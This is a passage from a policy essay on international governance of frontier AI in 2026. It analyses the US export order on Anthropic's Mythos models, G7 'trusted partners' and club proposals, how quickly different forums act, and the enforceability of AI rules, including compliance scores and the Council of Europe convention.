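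The order treated allies and rivals alike. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also shut out cyber defenders working for America's international partners. A club rewards its members with a benefit it withholds from outsiders, but the order treated every foreign country as an outsider.

At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, several delegates from other governments spoke to Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. One of the diplomats cited in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* said no statement on the matter was expected. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’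 access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. It could have turned a blanket ban into something like a club. But the diplomats described who might receive access, but not what partners would have to do in return. Unless partners had to test models, report incidents or accept a limit, they would only have been customers.

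Some of the leaders also wanted the technology to be available beyond a club's members. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz told reporters that its potential "should be available for all countries", according to The National (2026). If every country can have the models, access to them gives countries no reason to join a club.

The G7 leaders' formal statement on 17 June, *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), has one modest paragraph on AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the opportunities and risks. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from financial authorities, to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The text does not mention trusted partners.

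France's president, Emmanuel Macron, described a more ambitious plan at his closing press conference. None of the nine statements the leaders adopted was devoted to AI, but he said they had agreed to work on a platform through which democracies would set common standards and share information about security (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Ministers were to finalise it in September.

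### What became of the order and the scheme

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The phrase was the same as at Évian, but here it referred to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote again to say that exporting either model no longer required a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

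Anthropic, for its part, promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of "jailbreaks", methods of getting round a model's safeguards. The company hoped this might become a template for global coordination. But one government and a few of its own companies were shaping the rules, and the G7 had no part in the process.

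Washington kept its influence over access after the order ended. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, two people told CNBC that the government was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice previously left to the developers. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

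Allies then negotiated access one institution at a time. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first offered it access. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, although the British institute had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. Business Standard does not report whether the company or the government made that decision, but the effect on British officials planning next year's tests is much the same either way.

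Macron's platform did little better. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, used ministerial meetings in September and October to seek a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She told the French Senate that the United States would not join the other six members in a statement and wanted to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). A White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and expressed concern about bureaucracy.

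The October meeting produced a statement by the French chair, which did not need everyone's approval. *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press, made the meeting look more successful, saying that the ministers had agreed to strengthen cooperation and consider common methods of assessing risk. But *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) explains that the statement listed the high-level group only as an option. France planned to try again in December.

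In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a similar idea with G7 colleagues. A "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). No government had launched the board at that point.

Club theory suggests one reason for the American reluctance. Access to American models can attract France or Canada, but the United States already has those models, so the other members would have to offer it something else. Kirton suggests they could spare American companies from meeting eight sets of national regulations. The six other members and the EU control access to their own markets, so they could offer a single set of tests in place of several. That would be a real benefit, although Washington may think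 it can get the same result through trade pressure.

### The laboratory chiefs' proposals

At a closed lunch with the leaders on 17 June, two heads of leading American laboratories, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, proposed an alliance led by the United States to set rules for AI. Nothing binding came of it, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wanted the allies to trade in chips without China and to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, or access on set conditions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could take a leading role, according to CNBC's sources.

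The proposed U.S.-led coalition is close to a club in the strict sense, because Amodei named both the benefits and a country that would not receive them. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) compares it to a NATO for AI.

The international forum that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted would be more open. It would set "globally accepted" standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. Standards are unlikely to be globally accepted if China has no part in them. And if the forum published its standards and analysis for everyone, it would have little to withhold from non-members, so by Buchanan's reasoning it would not be a club.

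By mid-July all three had published plans for regulation that had more in common than their speeches did. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that each wanted independent testing of frontier models before release and a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

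That disagreement also matters to foreign governments. A US agency with the power to block a release could protect people in every country where the company would have sold the model. But it would answer only to the US government, and might apply tests that suited American security better than other countries' security. An international forum would give other countries a voice, but it could not stop a release unless national governments agreed to act on its findings.

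In response to such proposals, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said that any standards must be enforceable. This applies particularly to clubs, which can reward members for keeping a rule only if someone can check whether they have kept it and those who break it lose the benefit. Otherwise, a government could join, gain access and let its developers carry on as before.

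The companies have a large financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to go public when the order came. Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at will. An agreed procedure would reduce that risk. A coalition without China would also keep some of the American laboratories' cheapest competitors out of allied markets, and rich companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than new ones.

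The proposals may still be sound despite this. Amodei was asking for an agency that could block Anthropic's own products, which suggests the company cares about more than sales. Altman told the leaders, in remarks reported by Japan Today, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Governments could follow that advice by treating the plans as submissions from interested parties and having people without shares in the companies decide the details, above all who gets access and what the tests contain.

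### When one member owns the benefit

The events of June exposed a weakness in any club built on access to American models. One member controls the benefit and can withdraw it from the others without notice. A benefit worth 0.8 is enough to bring in the fifth country, which needs more than 0.7. But if that country expects to have access only three-quarters of the time, the benefit is worth 0.6 and the country stays out. To join, it would have to expect access more than seven-eighths of the time.

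The usual reply is that the United States would hurt itself by being unreliable. Macron argued at Évian that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. The quick end to the order gives this argument some support, but ENISA and the British institute were later denied Mythos 5.1, so the commercial incentive evidently has limits. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called the British case "just the start of what is to come". In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

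Allies can protect themselves by developing substitutes. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, observes that the leaders' session with AI executives at Évian included the head of an AI company from every G7 member, and that members are pursuing both cooperation with the United States and independence from it. The EU plans AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that would give the region its own capacity. This is a sensible precaution, but a good substitute also lowers the value of access, perhaps from 0.8 to 0.4, and leaves a club based on that access with less to offer.

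A written guarantee might help more. The United States could promise members advance notice of any restriction, or exempt their cybersecurity agencies and testing institutes from future orders. It could still break the promise, but that would do some damage to its reputation. A club would be sturdier if several members supplied its benefits, such as Dutch chipmaking equipment, British testing expertise and access to the European market, because no single government could then remove them all.

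### Outsiders and rival blocs

Exclusion may also drive outsiders towards a rival. In the example, a country that values the benefit at 0.8 gets 1.3 inside the club and 1.2 outside, so a rival bloc could keep it out by offering slightly more than 0.1. China already has something to offer, because its companies' best models are free to download.

The effect on China is probably small, because it has its own models and would not have joined for access to American ones. The countries in between are a greater concern. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that when the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in November, it extended the licence requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Brazil had been a guest at Évian five months earlier. A government in that position could reasonably conclude that good relations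 with the G7 do not secure its supply of American technology.

Defenders of clubs reply that outsiders can join, but this holds only if a country can qualify by changing its conduct. In Nordhaus's design, any country escapes the tariff by adopting the carbon price, so the penalty gives countries a reason to join. A coalition that excludes a country by name gives it no such reason, since no change in its conduct would earn it the benefit. Washington could use the new chip licences to encourage countries to join by granting them to those that require safety tests or report incidents. So far it has linked the licences only to the diversion of chips to China.

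Withholding some benefits from outsiders could also harm the club. A government might reserve detailed test results for members, but if it refused to warn an outsider about an attack in progress, the damage could spread back to the club. A club is therefore less necessary for incident notification than for the other two rules. For common tests, early access for members' testing institutes is a more promising reward, because the institutes want it and it helps them do the work the rule requires.

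If a club attracts countries by offering access to its members' best models, a hard limit on capability would make that offer less valuable over time. Members' models would stop improving at the limit while developers outside the club caught up. The club would have to bring in those developers' governments before that happened, or find a reward that did not depend on having the best model.

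## How quickly each forum can act

A group of countries that holds back its own developers has to bring in other countries before those countries' developers catch up, so it matters how long each forum takes. There are three times to measure, which people often lump together when they call a forum fast or slow: how long governments take to agree on a first text, how long it is before anyone applies it, and how long it takes to revise it once the technology has changed.

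### Four processes compared

The months in this table all count from the starting point in the first column.

| Process and starting point | First text | First applied | First revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process (leaders' mandate, May 2023) | 5 months: voluntary code, October 2023 | 21 months: companies begin reporting, February 2025 | 36 months: revised questionnaire, by May 2026 |
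| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (Global Digital Compact, September 2024) | 11 months: General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | 18 months: panel's first meeting, March 2026; 22 months: first report and Dialogue, July 2026 | A new report is due each year |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (mandate to negotiate, March 1985) | 30 months: treaty, September 1987 | 46 months: entry into force, January 1989 | 63 months: tighter limits agreed, June 1990 |
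| ISO/IEC 22989, a standard defining basic AI terms (committee's first meeting, April 2018) | 51 months: publication, July 2022 | Open to voluntary use from publication | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |

The G7 was easily the quickest to produce a code, but companies only began to report on how they applied it 16 months later, in February 2025. Developers could have followed the code from the day it appeared, but the public could only start to find out once reporting began. The later revision changed the reporting questionnaire, which is easier to alter than the code.

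The Montreal Protocol is not about AI, but it is a useful example because it has been through every stage and was quick for a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took 25 months from its drafting committee's first meeting to adoption, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

The ISO standard shows the risk of a long drafting period. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the standard came out, and the committee then had to start an amendment to cover generative AI.

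### How fast the models change

Anthropic previewed its first Mythos model in April 2026. It launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), and had Mythos 5.1 by September. Anthropic alone produced a new version every two or three months, and its competitors were releasing models in between.

If a new model comes out every two and a half months, writing the Hiroshima code would span two releases, the UN's first report about nine, and the ISO standard about 20. No forum is likely to finish a text before the next model comes out, and even the G7 could not have done so in 2026.

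Speed matters more for some rules than for others. A duty to notify other governments of serious incidents can stay much the same across models, because it depends on what happened and not on how the model works. Shared tests become outdated quickly. Once every new model can do what a test measures, the test no longer helps tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and new abilities require new tests. A hard limit on computing power also weakens with time, because developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power.

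Negotiators can allow for this by separating the parts of a rule that can change slowly from those that must change quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers without each of them ratifying the change. The tighter limits they agreed in June 1990 took effect about eight months later. They added new chemicals at the same meeting, but that change needed ratification and took about 25 months. An AI treaty could similarly put the duty to test in its main text and the tests in an annex that experts update. Governments would have to trust those experts, since an annex can make a mild duty much more demanding.

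### Why the G7 drafts quickly

According to *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), the G7 leaders who met in Hiroshima in May 2023 told ministers to set up a working group, cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The OECD surveyed the members to identify their common risks and opportunities. In September, ministers agreed to write a code for developers of advanced AI, and the leaders published it on 30 October, with a list of 11 actions.

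The small number of parties helped the G7 act quickly. Seven countries and the EU make 28 possible pairs that might disagree, while the UN's 193 members make 18,528. These figures exaggerate the difference because UN members usually negotiate in blocs, but a G7 host can still telephone every other member in one day. The G7 members had also accepted the OECD's AI principles beforehand, which gave them a starting point.

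The code was also soft law and needed no ratification, so leaders could publish it as soon as they agreed. A treaty among the same seven countries would have needed approval from several parliaments, and its drafters would have argued harder over each word.

The speed left little time for consultation. The European Commission's public survey on the draft principles was open only from 13 to 20 October. A large company with lawyers in Brussels can answer in a week, but a small charity or a university department may not even hear about the survey in time.

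The G7's small membership helps it act quickly only when every member is willing, because one refusal stops a joint text.

The G7 left the work of applying the code to the OECD, which had to write questions that companies could answer, collect the answers and publish them. In their May 2026 declaration, G7 ministers credited the Italian and Canadian presidencies with advancing the Reporting Framework that grew out of Japan's initiative. Permanent OECD staff kept the work going while the presidency passed from Japan to Italy, Canada and then France.

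National parliaments can be slower than any of these forums. France has led the effort to have G7 governments share information about AI incidents, but two years after the deadline of 17 October 2024, it still had not written an EU cybersecurity directive into French law. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* reports that the National Assembly took the bill off its agenda in October 2026, the day before a planned debate. The bill would require some 15,000 organisations to issue an alert within 24 hours of an incident. An international duty to notify other governments would also depend on national laws, and could be delayed just as long.

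### Why its attention wanders

Kirton counted the commitments on AI that G7 leaders made at each summit.

| Year | Host | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Canada | 24 |
| 2019 | France | 1 |
| 2020 | United States | 0 |
| 2021 | United Kingdom | 1 |
| 2022 | Germany | 0 |
| 2023 | Japan | 6 |
| 2024 | Italy | 25 |
| 2025 | Canada | 47 |

After a busy start, leaders almost ignored AI for four years and took it up again only after ChatGPT had made it hard to avoid. The share of their commitments that dealt with risks also fell, from 88% (21 of 24) in 2018 to 17% (eight commitments) in 2025.

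Kirton gives the 2025 total as 47 in one sentence and 49 in the next. The lower figure is probably right, because eight is 17% of 47 but 16% of 49. Scott, in *G7 France*, also puts AI at just over 67% of that year's 70 technology commitments, which comes to 47. The two counts differ for other years, though. Scott finds 23 commitments for 2018, and Scott's percentage for 2024 implies 28 or 29, where Kirton has 25.

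The totals are a crude measure. One promise in 2018, to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised people in AI, counts as three commitments. One of the six commitments made in 2023 set up the Hiroshima Process, which has probably had more effect than all 24 from 2018. The "risks" of 2018 were mostly matters such as privacy, digital security and retraining workers, so the fall from 88% to 17% shows a general turn from caution towards economic growth and is weak evidence about frontier safety in particular.

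The G7's agenda changes partly because each host picks its own priorities. But it also changed between the 2018 and 2025 summits, although Canada hosted both and Donald Trump was the American president at both. Governments had come to see AI differently in the meantime. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, describe a wider shift that year towards innovation, national control of technology and competition. They found frontier safety mostly absent from the 2025 summit, where leaders were also dealing with wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, trade and energy. The summit's main AI projects were meant to speed up adoption by governments and small firms.

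Leaders at a summit have two or three days together, and a crisis can take up most of that time. A government that wants steady work on AI safety should therefore use a summit to start a project and then hand it to officials who will still be working on it the following year.

### The ministers' meeting of October 2026

The G7's digital ministers negotiated for months before issuing their May 2026 declaration, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The declaration recognised that criminals and others might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but did not mention loss of control over AI.

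The ministers met again online on 20 October. France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models, which 春夏冬 describes from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The new text did mention loss of control, as a possible result of unintended behaviour by a model. According to the statement, ministers had also discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. These subjects had entered a G7 text within five months, but not all the members had put their names to it.

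The statement lists four existing G7 channels that deal with the security of AI:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group;
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies;
- the Cyber Expert Group of financial authorities;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which France placed under the foreign ministers.

These groups do overlapping work. The Cybersecurity Working Group's 2026 declaration, as quoted by cybersecitalia.it (2026), covers attackers' use of language models and attacks on the models themselves, such as tampering or theft of sensitive data. In a statement published by HM Treasury (2025), the Cyber Expert Group encouraged governments to monitor AI's cybersecurity risks and work with companies and universities.

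Suppose an AI agent broke into a bank's systems in one country using a server in another. The G7, the OECD, the UN and standards bodies would all have some reason to respond, and officials might take the first day to work out who was in charge. One option is to create a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the four, including when a serious problem develops quickly.

The American objection that such a group would create needless bureaucracy has some force, because a fifth body could add another step before anyone acted. A lighter arrangement might be enough for incident notification. In 1997 the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) set up a network of police contacts who answer requests about computer crime at any hour, and many other countries have since joined. A similar list of contacts for AI incidents would need no new committee, and warnings would not have to wait in a public mailbox.

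The finance ministers got further that October than the digital ministers, agreeing to hold tabletop exercises in which officials talk through their response to an imagined AI cyberattack. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that authorities will use the results to revise their manuals, and that private banks may take part. The leaders had asked finance officials to look into AI risks only four months earlier, but these officials already worked together, and an exercise does not oblige a government to restrain its companies.

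On 9 November, 20 days after the chair's statement, Macron had government signatures on the Paris Call. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first governments to sign. Only Canada and France belong to the G7. Macron avoided the American veto by collecting willing signatories, so the text reached 10 companies but not the US government, which has the most power over the largest of them. Although the declaration refers to the urgency of "immediate results", Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable for implementation.

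### The UN can be quick too

The UN panel's first report came 22 months after the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that included the plan for the panel. But the panel's 40 experts spent only about three months on the report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Governments spent most of the remaining time negotiating the panel's terms and choosing its members.

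They will not have to repeat most of that work. The panel now exists and reports every year, so its advice may keep up with the technology better than a G7 code that leaders revisit when they have time. But one company can release several models in a year, so the panel may also need to publish shorter updates.

The UN might need longer than those three months to write a rule. The panel describes evidence without telling governments what to do, and its members are independent experts who did not need 193 governments to approve their wording. In the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which takes longer but makes it harder for them to disown the findings later.

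The Security Council has acted faster than any process in the table. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime. The decision bound states without ratification by their parliaments, although many states then had to change their laws.

The UN Security Council heard from the heads of the main laboratories, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, at its meeting on AI in September 2026, according to Clubic. However, arranging a meeting is easier than agreeing on what to do. In 2001 the five permanent members agreed on what had to be done, but they do not agree on frontier AI, and it might take a disaster to change that.

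### The cryptography disclosures

Late in 2026, companies used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. A few agencies and companies managed the response, and none of the forums in the table visibly took part.

Some of the findings were public. In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption that uses 1024-bit keys. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers. One described a new attack. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that this attack did not break the two American standards built on lattice mathematics, but expected the attack to improve. By 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, had assessed the work and said it remained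 confident in its standards. Anyone with the necessary training could read the papers and check that judgement.

Other findings remain secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that they concern cryptography now in use and led American officials to urge a faster switch away from it, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. According to *The New York Times*, the National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

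There is a good case for this secrecy. Publishing a weakness before anyone can fix it helps attackers, and a weakness discussed in a meeting of 193 governments would be hard to keep secret. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing. But replacing cryptography can take years, because it is built into so many devices and programs.

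But keeping the findings secret withholds important information from people who need it. A central bank in Indonesia knows that it should hurry, but not which of its systems to replace first. Independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. Britain's cybersecurity agency knew enough to say that the secret findings were separate from Anthropic's papers, so at least one ally had some information, but there is no public list of who else was told. The NSA also has mixed interests, because a weakness that endangers the American communications it protects may help it intercept foreign ones.

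Secrecy may not last anyway. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. If a Chinese laboratory finds the same weaknesses next spring, countries that were not told about them will have lost several months they could have used to prepare.

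An agreement on incident notification could deal with this by setting a deadline. A government that learned of such a weakness could keep the details to a small group at first, but by the deadline it would have to tell other governments which systems to replace. It might ask for more time, but would have to give its reasons to someone other than its own intelligence agency.

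## What makes an international AI rule enforceable

A rule is enforceable to the degree that others can detect a breach and penalize it. A government that misses a deadline for warning others about a broken cipher, for example, may lose nothing. Detection and penalties are not much use without each other. Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking a rule and lose 15 if caught. With a one-in-two chance of detection, its expected loss is 7.5, so it still gains on average by cheating. The chance of detection must rise above two in three before cheating leaves it worse off. If the penalty doubles to 30, a chance above one in three is enough, but no penalty would deter a government that had no chance of being caught.

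A rule can be legally binding and still do badly on both counts.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" combines several things that can vary separately, as Abbott, Keohane and colleagues argued in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). They proposed three scales:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule binds a state in law. A state that breaks a binding rule owes reparation, and the injured state may retaliate in proportion.
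- **Precision** is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
- **Delegation** is how far states have authorised a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

Precise wording matters more in international rules than in domestic ones. A domestic court can decide what "reasonable care" means, but few international courts have that power over governments, so each government mostly interprets a vague promise for itself. However, precise rules are not always stricter. A sign that tells people to drive slowly may slow down drivers who usually do 50 miles an hour, while a limit of 55 would not require them to change their speed.

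In the table, the ratings of the Montreal Protocol come from Abbott and colleagues. The others apply their scales to newer texts.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code for AI developers, 2023 | Low: voluntary | Low to moderate: 11 actions, with much left to the developer's judgement | Low: the OECD publishes companies' reports but cannot rule that one has broken the code |
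| UN General Assembly resolution on the AI panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Low: the Assembly can only recommend what states do about AI | High on how the panel works, low on how states should treat developers | Low to moderate: experts gather evidence but do not judge states |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | High for states that ratify it, once it is in force | Low | Low |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |

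None of the three AI texts imposes a duty that is both binding and precise. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) stresses that governments and other actors often prefer softer arrangements. Abbott and colleagues find such arrangements typical of subjects on which governments disagree about the rules and guard their independence, and frontier AI is such a subject.

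Vague or non-binding texts can lead to stricter rules later. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 convention that was binding but so general that it required little. UN General Assembly declarations can also change what governments expect of one another, and sometimes lead to a treaty or to customary law, which binds states because they treat a practice as a legal duty.

These scales describe a rule's legal form. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out how much a rule requires of governments and whether they comply, so a treaty could score high on all three scales and require almost nothing.

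### Shallow promises are easy to keep

The depth of an agreement is how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. This definition comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's 1996 paper *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, which replied to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement. Those scholars attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or events outside a government's control. They recommended openness, technical help and better ways of settling disputes, and had little faith in punishment.

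Downs and colleagues argued that a high rate of compliance with treaties may mean only that governments promised things that were easy to do. Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues illustrated the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts there, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

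They also modeled two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other kept its word. The prospect that the other country will raise its tariffs again deters cheating. The threat of two periods of such punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of ending cooperation for good can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because with deeper cuts the gain from cheating exceeds the loss from any punishment.

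The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much governments care about the future. More important for AI is the general result that deeper promises need heavier punishments to enforce them, and that some are too deep for any available punishment to work.

Both sides of this argument are partly right about frontier AI. When OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach through a public mailbox, the problem looked more like poor procedure than defiance, and a list of contacts would have fixed part of it. But a government that let its developers cross a hard limit would more likely do so deliberately to gain an advantage, and good administration would not stop it.

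### What the G7's compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks each year whether members have kept a selection of their summit promises. Its analysts score each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or acting against the promise. They then convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%, so a member that has only started work gets 50%.

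The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. The average score was +0.61, or 80%, but members fully complied in about two-thirds of cases. Of the 160 scores (20 commitments for each of eight members, counting the EU), 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for failure.

The promise on AI in small and medium-sized firms scored 88%. Six members complied fully, and Japan and the United States complied partly. But the promise was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs", so a government that already had such a programme could largely comply by continuing it.

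The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for a critical minerals market based on common standards. No member fully complied, with five scoring 0 and France, Germany and Japan scoring −1. This promise required members to agree on something new, including minimum criteria for the market.

The contrast is what Downs and colleagues would expect, but two promises are weak evidence. Joint work can stall for reasons unrelated to the burden it places on members, and a roadmap is only a document. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) contains an apparent counterexample. It gave every member full marks for keeping a promise to make about $50 billion in loans available to Ukraine. But even a promise this large can be shallow, since income from frozen Russian assets was to repay the loans and the members already wanted to support Ukraine.

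For AI alone, Kirton gives an average of 92% since 2018. It rests on four promises out of the 57 on AI that leaders made between 2018 and 2024:

| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | To promote training and reskilling for new jobs | 75% |
| 2019 | To keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| 2021 | To aim to rally partners around an open, "human centric" approach to AI | 94% |
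| 2023 | To have ministers set up the Hiroshima Process | 100% |

None of these required a government to restrain a developer. The average also depends on which promises the analysts choose. It is 74% in Scott's wider set of 22 assessed promises on digital technology.

Such scores can show whether governments took visible steps toward what they had promised, and allow rough comparisons between members. They also show how much elections can affect whether governments keep political promises. By December 2024, the United States had scored 95% on the promises of that year's summit. By the following May, four months after Donald Trump returned to office, its score had fallen to 75%.

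But the scores cannot show whether a promise caused the action that followed it, or how much difference it made. The analysts are volunteers who work from public information. That is reasonable for checking a spending programme, but it would not let them detect a secret training run. If every G7 member scored 100% on a hard limit, it would show only that nobody had publicly caught a member breaking the limit.

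### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). States that join must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also have measures to identify and reduce risks, set up independent oversight, and report within two years on what they have done.

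The treaty addresses all three example rules but contains little that a government could clearly break. On incidents, parties must exchange "relevant and useful information" about significant effects, "as appropriate". On testing, they must require tests before a system's first use "where appropriate". On limits, each party must assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but may conclude that none do.

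Three provisions on scope matter for frontier AI:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- **Private companies.** Governments must address the risks that companies create, but may choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures".
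- **Research.** The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty to exchange information still applies to research.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the convention's national security exemption as a blanket one, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exceptions across the national rules it examined. Governments increasingly treat the most capable models as security assets, so the exemption could cover the systems that a hard limit is meant to restrain.

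Opinio Juris also warns that the duty concerning companies is unclear, which matters because private companies build nearly all frontier models. Governments already differ in how they approach it. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

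In late October 2026, the database listed 21 signatories. The Council of Europe counts all the G7 members among them, though France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. China and Australia had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification leaves four to go, and three of those must come from member states because the EU is not one. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

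Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the result "expressive hard law". Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting binding rules without having to change much at home. Portfolio suggests that some may be slow to ratify because they do not want a conference of the parties interpreting the convention and monitoring how they apply it. Signing still legally bars a government from acting to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

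Enforcement would remain weak once the convention was in force. The conference of the parties can make recommendations, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Any party can leave on about three months' notice. Negotiators could not easily add a hard limit later, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

### An inspectorate like the IAEA

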